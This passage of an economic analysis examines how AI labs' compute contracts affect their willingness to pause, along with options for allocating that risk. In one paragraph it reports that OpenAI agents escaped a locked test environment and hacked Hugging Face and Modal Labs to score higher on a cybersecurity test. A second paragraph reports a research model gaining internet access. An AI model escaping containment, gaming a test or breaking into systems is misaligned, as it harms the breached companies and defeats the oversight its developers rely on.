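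At 73%, the six-month halt in the worked example would cost the lab $4.4 billion instead of $3 billion. A real halt might cost less, because research also includes small experiments and safety work that a ban on large training runs would probably allow.

Anthropic could have avoided much of this cost in 2026, because about half of its computing bill in the third quarter was for short-term capacity that it could let lapse. Avoiding the cost will be harder once the payments it has scheduled fall due. The table assumes that the 73% stays the same, that Anthropic stops all research computing and that it finds no other use for the chips.

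| $ billion per quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | Average, late 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | 9.9 | 29.3 |
| Research share, at 73% | 7.2 | 21.4 |
| Short-term capacity the lab could drop | 5.0 | 0 |
| Idle but still owed | 2.2 | 21.4 |

Some of the later payments are cancelable, so $21.4 billion is a high estimate, but a halt would still cost several times more in 2028 than in 2026. Anthropic's actions in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what it would do once the long contracts make up most of its bill.

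Customers could also take over the idle chips. Moving all of Anthropic's research computing to customers would multiply the capacity available to them by 3.7. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing in the third quarter, so customers would probably have used some of the added capacity immediately. If their use grew 47% a quarter, as revenue did, they would fill the rest in about ten months. This supports the argument that spare capacity makes the split of losses less important, but only while demand is growing quickly.

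### Amodei's limit on buying

In February 2026, Amodei described to Dwarkesh Patel a limit on how much computing Anthropic would buy, enough to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue but not trillions. Anthropic's contracts since then roughly fit that limit. Covering the payments scheduled from late 2027 to 2030 would take about $200 billion of revenue a year. That is still a large bet, since Anthropic's revenue in the quarter when he spoke was $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year.

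His caution may have been expensive. If short-term computing cost 50% more than long-term, as assumed earlier, Anthropic could have saved about $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term computing in the third quarter by ordering more in advance. That is three times its operating loss. However, Anthropic may have bought short-term capacity because long-term capacity wasn't ready, rather than because it had ordered cautiously.

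Anthropic now plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent on the five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. A lab that feared a stall above all would keep paying more for short-term computing, because it could give that up sooner. Anthropic seems cautious about the size of its commitments but increasingly willing to make them hard to leave.

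Anthropic is also borrowing from its suppliers. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. These suppliers would lose money if Anthropic failed, so Anthropic is partly risking other people's money. But Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, so Broadcom has at least considered the risk. Suppliers also know far more about a lab's use of computing than the small investors Scherer worries about.

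### A delayed training run and a conditional promise

Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It disclosed the delay in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). By the time of the prospectus, Anthropic had promised suppliers $900.9 billion. The total may have been smaller during the delay, which EconoTimes doesn't date.

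The delay weakens the claim that heavy commitments leave a lab no room to slow down. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's research computing costs about $2.4 billion a month, so a one-month delay could have idled at most that much. The real figure was probably far lower, because the chips could run other experiments or serve customers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying. The decision shows that the company will accept a short delay to protect a valuable asset, but not that it would give up revenue for the public's safety.

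Anthropic's promise to slow down for the public's sake depends on what its rivals do. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It argued that pausing alone would mainly change which lab was in front.

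OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, and Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This doesn't break Anthropic's promise, since one rival had stopped part of its work for two weeks and nobody had verified the pause. But Anthropic's response suggests that one lab's pause is unlikely to set off others.

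Felstead gives US antitrust law as another reason for this. The law treats most agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever their purpose, and a joint pause looks like one. The features that would make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, would also help prove in court that the companies had an agreement. A lab that pauses by itself runs little legal risk. Labs might therefore fail to pause together even if they owed their suppliers nothing.

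### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI is a harder test for the claim that debts force labs to race, because it was losing more money. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts leaked to the press and summarised by Cape Fear Advisors. Its obligations had also grown since August 2025, when it had not yet made its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft. That commitment is about a third of the $730.4 billion of signed contracts in AIStockWire's November 2026 tally.

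On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then gradually resumed the work under tighter controls. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which had not restarted when OpenAI published its account on August 18. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

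OpenAI stopped again from September 20 to October 1, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It reported this in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. At the worked example's rent of $12 billion per gigawatt per year, 25 idle days would cost about $0.8 billion per gigawatt, or 7% of a year's rent. OpenAI's actual cost per gigawatt was lower, because each pause covered only part of its work. OpenAI accepted that cost even though it was far from profitable and had promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, so fixed payments don't make every delay unaffordable.

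The pauses are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would give up revenue for long. Its agents had just broken into other companies, so continuing unchanged would have risked lawsuits, new regulation and another breach. A lab that cared only about protecting its business might have done the same, which fits Amodei's view that a company with a lot to lose is careful. OpenAI also later released Astra, one of the models that had prompted the slowdown.

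OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, which checks models' activity for signs of dangerous behavior, uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The Next Web reported that OpenAI won't charge customers for this. While chips are scarce, monitoring takes computing away from research or paying users. If demand fell and a take-or-pay contract required a lab to pay for idle chips anyway, the same monitoring would cost it almost nothing extra. Such contracts could therefore help safety during a stall, provided the lab stayed solvent.

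### What OpenAI proposes for everyone

OpenAI has said it will push for international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

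A lab with large fixed payments has good reason to prefer limits that also bind its rivals. But a debt-free lab that feared its rivals would want the same thing, so the proposal doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

It is also unclear how much weight to give a proposal that a lab can make without giving anything up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits.

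### The reasons that employees give

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The signatories came from Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to pay their bills, so if their employees feel the same pressure, it can't come only from a lab's need to meet its computing payments.

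Many signers presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which makes their signatures more persuasive. But Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition partly reflects what management was willing to accept. Employees also risk much less by asking a government to act than by refusing to work on a model.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up more. He left his job because he believed the company was racing OpenAI to build systems that people might be unable to control. Like the petitioners, he blamed the race, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't.

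People inside and outside the labs most often cite rivalry to explain the labs' decisions, and this supports the view that how losses would be split matters little. But rivalry is easier to admit to than debt, and most employees have never seen the computing contracts. If an executive decided to keep training models because of a payment due in 2028, the staff might hear only that a competitor was catching up.

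### Google, which pays from other profits

Google would bear most of the loss on its own data centers. If labs built too much mainly because others would bear their losses, Google should be more restrained than they are. But it hasn't been, as its parent, Alphabet, planned to invest up to $205 billion in 2026, about three times what Anthropic had to pay its suppliers in the year starting in September.

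The comparison is imperfect because Google also builds for its customers. Anthropic alone has promised it at least $121.3 billion, so some of Google's spending depends on a lab's commitments. Google has also begun to use outside money. In June it was planning to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and in the third quarter Alphabet's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations.

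Google is very profitable and has little need for AI revenue to pay its debts, yet it is expanding at least as hard as the labs. Fear of falling behind could explain this, as could a belief that the computing will pay for itself. Neither explanation depends on someone else bearing the loss. A better test would be whether Google kept training at full speed when OpenAI paused, but outsiders can't see its training schedule.

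### Have investors or suppliers pressed a lab to continue?

None of these accounts mentions a lender, supplier or shareholder who urged a lab to keep training. That is only weak evidence that none did, since such a request would normally be private. The contracts and share structures are a better guide to who would have a reason to apply pressure and who would be able to.

A supplier with a take-or-pay contract gets the same payment whether the lab trains a model or leaves the chips idle. It has a reason to object to a pause only if it fears that lost revenue would leave the lab unable to pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, which a pause could make less valuable, but they also compete with it and could win its customers during one. They could also hurt Anthropic by putting their own computing needs first, a risk it warns about in its prospectus, according to Forlini.

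Investors can't easily outvote Anthropic's management, given the founders' special share and the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has also created Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. EconoTimes reported in November that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company wouldn't let business or political pressure set the pace of development. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress and reduce its revenue. The shares still opened 34% above their offer price, though investors may simply have thought such delays unlikely.

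Investor pressure in the autumn mostly favored less spending. In October, shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, fell more than 30% as investors compared the industry's spending with its revenue, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. Falling share prices make it more expensive for these companies to raise money, so some of the people who would bear the losses are starting to charge for the risk. That weakens Scherer's argument as it applies to shareholders, but it doesn't protect households whose utility has built a plant.

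### Few cases, short pauses and strong demand

Two labs and three delays can't separate the four arguments. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that commitments do or don't discourage labs from pausing. If commitments do discourage it, a lab might still stop after a serious security breach 60% of the time. If they don't, it might stop 90% of the time. Seeing one such pause should lower that person's confidence that commitments matter from 50% to only 40%:

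0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

OpenAI's second pause adds less than the first, because the same managers were responding to a similar problem.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies announce pauses but rarely announce that they considered one and decided against it. If commitments had stopped a lab from pausing in 2026, the public would probably not know.

Strong demand is the larger difficulty. Every lab had uses for its chips, and Anthropic was short of them. Investors were still buying shares, so no lab had to choose between stopping a training run and paying its suppliers. Commitments should affect a lab's behavior most when its revenue is falling and its cash is low, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet faced that with contracts of this size.

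Anthropic may soon face a more informative choice. According to Rijo, it said in November that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its safety policy sets for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Reaching that threshold could trigger extra safety rules. If those rules delayed training by several months, the delay would be much longer than any so far, and would come in a year when Anthropic owes its suppliers at least $70.7 billion.

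## Choose who should carry the risk: the options and what each costs

Anthropic has already signed most of the contracts it will be paying on for the next few years. It hasn't signed the later ones, and utilities and lenders haven't yet committed to many of the sites that would serve them. Regulators, lenders, lab boards and governments can therefore still decide who would lose money on the next round if scaling stalled. They all face a trade-off, because a lab that must pay for its own unused capacity has less reason to overbuild, but once it has signed, those payments can make a pause more expensive.

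### The utility regulator

In the worked example, the utility still has to recover $1.8 billion of the $3 billion cost of its gas plant when the data center's 14-year contract ends. Each extra year of contract would cut that balance by $86 million, so a 20-year contract would leave $1.3 billion. But under the longer contract, the data center's operator would owe power charges through four generations of chips instead of about three.

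A regulator could also keep the 14-year contract and make the data center pay off the plant within it:

$3 billion / 14 − $3 billion / 35 = $129 million more in the first year

That is about 1% of the lab's rent for the site, and the extra charge shrinks every year because the utility earns its return on a smaller balance. Washington State's regulators did something similar, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission, when they approved a settlement that shortened the accounting life of two units at the Colstrip coal plant so that less would remain unpaid if the plant closed early. A Colorado legislator, Chris Hansen, objected that this method raises bills, which is a good objection when households pay the higher charge, but here the data center would pay it. Other customers would end up with a paid-off plant that had 21 years left, so the regulator might offer the data center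 a discount if it stayed. Neither change helps much if the site can cut its use and pay only 60% of the charge.

A parent company's guarantee protects the utility if the operator fails. If the operator in the example closed after year 3, it would owe an exit fee of $2.2 billion, and the utility would hold $0.4–1.3 billion in collateral. A solvent parent that had guaranteed the contract would pay the whole fee, reducing the utility's unrecovered cost from $1.9–2.8 billion to $1.0 billion. Developers without a rich parent would lose business to those that have one.

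Regulators often excuse financially strong companies from posting collateral. Maryland's failed bill would have excused customers with a credit rating of at least A− and liquid assets of more than ten times the collateral. A regulator could repeat that test every year, but a downgraded company would then have to post collateral just when it was short of cash.

An operator can also bring its own power plant or pay for a new one. That would add $3 billion to the operator's $50 billion, and the operator would keep whatever value the plant had after a stall. Other customers would still share the cost of regional lines. Only a new plant would keep the operator's demand from raising the regional capacity price, because buying the output of an existing plant takes supply from everyone else.

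Building in stages limits how much a utility can waste. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg, of the energy research group RMI, argue in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* that planning for the whole system can lower costs and preserve flexibility, because individual requests are now so large and uncertain. Suppose the utility builds the $3 billion plant in four blocks, each costing 10% more than a quarter of the single plant. If demand stalls after two blocks, it has spent $1.65 billion and saved $1.35 billion. If demand never stalls, it has spent $0.3 billion extra. Staging is cheaper on average if the chance of a stall is above:

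0.3 / (0.3 + 1.35) = 18%

If the utility could sell the idle half of the single plant for half its cost, the threshold would rise to 33%. Staging also makes a fast-growing customer wait for power, which slows scaling more directly than the other terms do.

Finally, the regulator can make shareholders pay for bad forecasts. In the earlier example, shareholders would gain about $54 million from a $1 billion plant, so they would build only if the chance of recovering nothing was below 5%. If they had to bear half the cost of a failed plant, as FERC's 1988 policy on abandoned projects required, the threshold would be 54 / (54 + 500), or about 10%. That would discourage a utility from building for a doubtful customer, but investors might demand a higher return on everything else the utility builds, which households would pay.

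These terms mainly affect households. Power is such a small part of an AI lab's costs that none of the terms would change its plans much on cost alone.

### Data centers that leave the grid

Strict terms might drive data centers off the public grid. In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, Pomerantz (2026) of the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, describes a 7.6-gigawatt data center that Amazon is developing in West Texas with its own gas plants. Thirty miles away, Microsoft and Chevron are developing another of about 2 gigawatts. Neither would help pay for the grid. If Google had done the same in Indiana, AES Indiana's other customers would have lost the $300–770 million that the utility expects Google to contribute to its fixed costs.

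Those customers would also have escaped the risk of a stranded plant. By the earlier break-even calculation, they would be better off without any site that had more than a 16% chance of failing, if a failed site paid only its exit fee. If an off-grid plant goes unused, its owner can't pass the loss to ratepayers. But the owner can build without waiting for the utility, which speeds up scaling. People nearby get more pollution. BloombergNEF figures cited by Pomerantz suggest that building all the off-grid gas projects now in development would raise US power-sector emissions by 20–33%, although many are speculative.

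Pomerantz replies that companies leave because utilities are slow and can take five to seven years to connect them. He proposes that governments offer faster access to data centers that pay for their power in ways that benefit all customers. That trade looks attractive in the worked example, where fourteen years of minimum power payments are worth $1.8 billion today and one year of the site's rent is $12 billion. A developer still waiting for a connection hasn't bought its chips, so a year's delay costs it much less than $12 billion, but a lab short of computing capacity would probably accept a longer contract to get its site a year sooner.

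Pomerantz expects utilities to resist the reforms at least as hard as data center developers will, because the reforms threaten utilities' profits. A faster connection is a fair exchange only if outsiders can check the terms. He reports that Alabama Power redacted every key number in its data center contracts and proposed that new contracts take effect after 45 days unless regulators object.

### The lender or cloud company

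A supplier that doubts a lab's future can ask for collateral. That protects the supplier but leaves less for the lab's other creditors in a bankruptcy. It also takes cash from the lab. Collateral of 10% on Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments would take about $90 billion, more than two-thirds of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. The lab would sign for less computing, but it would also have less money to get through a pause or a slump, and a lab that can't cover its debts is the most tempted to gamble.

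Suppliers charge more for shorter commitments because they are left with the chips when demand falls. They usually want the right to leave as well. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could use its 90-day exit to cancel Anthropic's contract in a shortage and sell the same capacity back at two or three times the price, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). He expected newly elected governors to slow data center construction, which would make existing sites more valuable. Tripling the price would raise Anthropic's bill from $3.1 billion to $9.3 billion a month, above its average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Musk answered that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, which would earn less if computing became plentiful.

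An exit right that either side can use therefore makes it cheaper for a lab to stop training, but gives it a reason to train as much as possible while it still has the chips. If the lab leaves in order to pause, a competitor could also end up training on the same chips. Musk has said that SpaceX would be happy to have back the capacity it rents to Anthropic, and 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) notes that SpaceX could use the chips for its own Grok models. A lab might do better to pay for an exit right that only it can use, or for a cap on the renewal price.

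The right to resell capacity lets a lab recover money without ending the contract. The SpaceX deal shows how well this can work in a shortage. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Anthropic still paid $1.25 billion a month for capacity that SpaceX couldn't use well. Resale can also be difficult because the supplier would be competing with its own customer, and a chip maker may want a say in who uses its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* mentions a report that Nvidia had told cloud providers they could lease its chips only to customers it approved.

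Resale is worth most to a lab that pauses for safety while demand is strong. In an industry-wide slump, resale would recover little, and the supplier would keep most of its protection.

### The lab's board

A board can stagger the end dates of its contracts. Suppose a lab buys $20 billion of computing a year on five-year contracts, and its needs fall by 40%, leaving $8 billion a year unused. If every contract ends on the same date, the lab pays for between one and five more years of unused capacity, which comes to $24 billion on average and $40 billion at worst. If a fifth of the contracts end each year, it pays $12 billion in total, with $8 billion in the first year and $4 billion in the second. But it then has to renew a fifth of its computing every year at whatever the price is at the time, and its suppliers have less long-term income to borrow against.

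A cash reserve helps only until it runs out. Anthropic would need $117 billion to cover even one year of payments at the level scheduled for late 2027 to 2030. If shareholders expect a 10% return and safe investments pay 4%, holding that reserve costs them about $7 billion a year. With it, the lab could stop for several months without asking anyone for money. A board could require the lab to add to the reserve with each new contract, which would also discourage it from signing too many.

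Some funding terms could undo this protection. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contract. If a long pause reduced revenue, the lab might lose that money just when it needed it. Broadcom's notes carry 13% interest instead of 9% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. A board that wants the freedom to pause should negotiate exceptions to terms like these as well as to the computing contracts.

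Anthropic's directors have legal room to pay for such exceptions because the company must balance shareholders' interests against its public benefit purpose. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that decision is largely up to the founders, who can overrule the company's trust if employees side with them.

### A clause that suspends payments during a safety halt

A lab that uses a termination right gives up the capacity permanently. If it expected to resume training, it would prefer to pause payments and keep its claim on the capacity.

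No public document shows that any AI computing contract has such a clause. The disclosed ways out of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft involve failures by the supplier, and OpenAI's terms are mostly unknown. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, so a hidden clause is possible. It seems unlikely, though. Rijo explains that the rules let a company withhold only information that isn't material, and a clause that could suspend billions of dollars of payments would be hard to call immaterial.

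The closest known example is Musk's claim that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement left this out, and it's unclear whether the contract includes it. Even if it does, SpaceX would decide when to use it, so it wouldn't help a lab that wanted to stop voluntarily.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what a suspension clause would cost. A six-month halt idles half of the site, which costs the lab $3 billion in rent. If the clause excused the lab from paying that, the operator would still collect $3 billion over the six months. It would owe the same amount: $2.5 billion in loan repayments, $0.4 billion in interest at 8% and about $0.1 billion for power. Half the rent for six months is therefore about the most the operator could give up without missing a loan payment. Suspending a larger share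 of the rent, or suspending it for longer, would need the lenders' consent.

If the chance of such a halt is 10% a year, the clause costs the operator $0.3 billion a year on average, or 2.5% of the rent. The operator would probably charge more than that, because a halt would affect all its customers at once. It could charge less if the lab paid the missed rent later, although by then the chips would be older.

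The harder problem is deciding what counts as a safety halt. A lab whose sales were falling could announce one to escape its bills. Suppliers would therefore want a trigger outside the lab's control, such as a government order or an outside evaluator's finding. A clause that applied only when rivals also stopped would be safer commercially, but it might bring back the antitrust problem. Felstead thinks separate agreements between each lab and a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between labs, though a court might still see them as a limit on output.

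### What governments can do

If a government refuses to guarantee data center debt, it protects taxpayers and makes lenders charge for the full risk of default, so labs and their suppliers build somewhat less. This works only if lenders believe the government won't bail them out later. It also doesn't help a lab that wants to pause after signing data center contracts.

A government that gives guarantees can attach conditions. In the worked example's demand shortfall, the lenders lose $4.4 billion of the $10 billion they are still owed. If the government required them to bear the first $2.5 billion, its own loss would be $1.9 billion, and the lenders would still have a reason to check whether the lab could pay. A government could also cover only losses from a halt that it had ordered or verified, which would leave ordinary business risks, such as a drop in demand, with the labs.

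A cheaper option is a rule that could require every large lab to publish its minimum payments by year and its rights to cancel. Investors can read Anthropic's cancellation terms because the company had to file a prospectus before it could sell shares to the public, but OpenAI has made no such filing, as AIStockWire noted. Labs might lose some bargaining power if suppliers could see what their competitors had agreed to. But lenders, pension funds and utility regulators would be better able to price the risk, and mispriced risk lets a lab build too much at others' expense.

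An agreed halt would also require a way to check that labs had stopped. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log all their computing and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much goes to research that makes models more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. They want these reports to go first into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 covers, then into financial filings, where a false figure could bring real liability. The audited reports could also trigger a suspension clause.

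Governments could also share the cost of the halt. By the high estimate in the previous section, Anthropic's idle research computing in 2028 would cost it $21.4 billion a quarter, or about $43 billion over six months. Paying half would cost taxpayers about $21 billion for one lab. That money would go toward contracts the lab chose to sign, and a lab that expected it might sign more. A government could avoid most of that by selling labs insurance in advance. In the worked example, with a 10% yearly chance of a halt, covering half of the $3 billion would justify a premium of $0.15 billion a year per gigawatt. The lab would still bear the other half, which would give it a reason to find other uses for the chips.

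Congress would have to pass the law first. Felstead argues that if it required labs to stop at set levels of capability, most of the antitrust risk would disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. In June he saw no sign that such a law was imminent. The law could also state whether labs still owe their suppliers during a halt, so that courts wouldn't have to interpret hundreds of pages of contract.

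### Options that ease both sides

| Option | Effect on the decision to build | Effect on a lab that wants to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Longer power contracts | Slightly more expensive | Slightly more to pay |
| Paying upfront for grid equipment | More expensive | No bill for it during the pause |
| More collateral | More expensive | Less cash to live on |
| Two-way exit rights | Cheaper to commit | Payments stop, but a rival may get the chips |
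| A cash reserve for each contract | More expensive | Bills covered for months |
| A suspension clause the lab pays for | Slightly more expensive | Fewer bills |
| No public guarantees | Lenders charge more | Little change |

Upfront payments, reserves and suspension clauses help with both problems if the lab pays for them, because it then bears the cost before or when it signs. The timing makes little difference to a lab with plenty of money, which can't recover a minimum payment whether or not it trains. It matters a great deal to a lab that is short of cash, because a bill that falls due during a pause pushes the lab to resume, while one it paid three years earlier doesn't.

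A lab can also pause its most worrying work without idling the chips. In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, capabilities research falls from 66% of a lab's computing to 20%, and customers' share rises from about a fifth to 51%. If the value of customers' computing rises with the square root of the amount, as one model discussed earlier assumes, the shift would raise that value by about 60%. The extra revenue would help pay suppliers, so the more a lab owes, the more attractive this option is compared with a full pause. It works only if customers want the capacity, which they wouldn't in a demand shortfall.

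Computing for safety research is harder to provide. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that taking it from customers, and doing most of the research early, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under milder assumptions. But customers provide revenue, so a lab with heavy fixed payments would find their computing the hardest to take. Taking the computing from capability research would protect current revenue but delay better models. In the paper's baseline, a rule that also cut capability research reduced the risk by no more than one further percentage point. A lab that could suspend part of its payments could divert some computing from customers without running short of money.

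Most of these terms are easiest to get before a lab signs, or when a supplier wants something changed. Google and Anthropic amended their March 2026 contract several times through October, so they do reopen large deals. Anthropic also expects to buy another $125–150 billion of Google's chip capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Sean notes is not yet in its table of obligations. The agreement for that purchase could still include a suspension clause.
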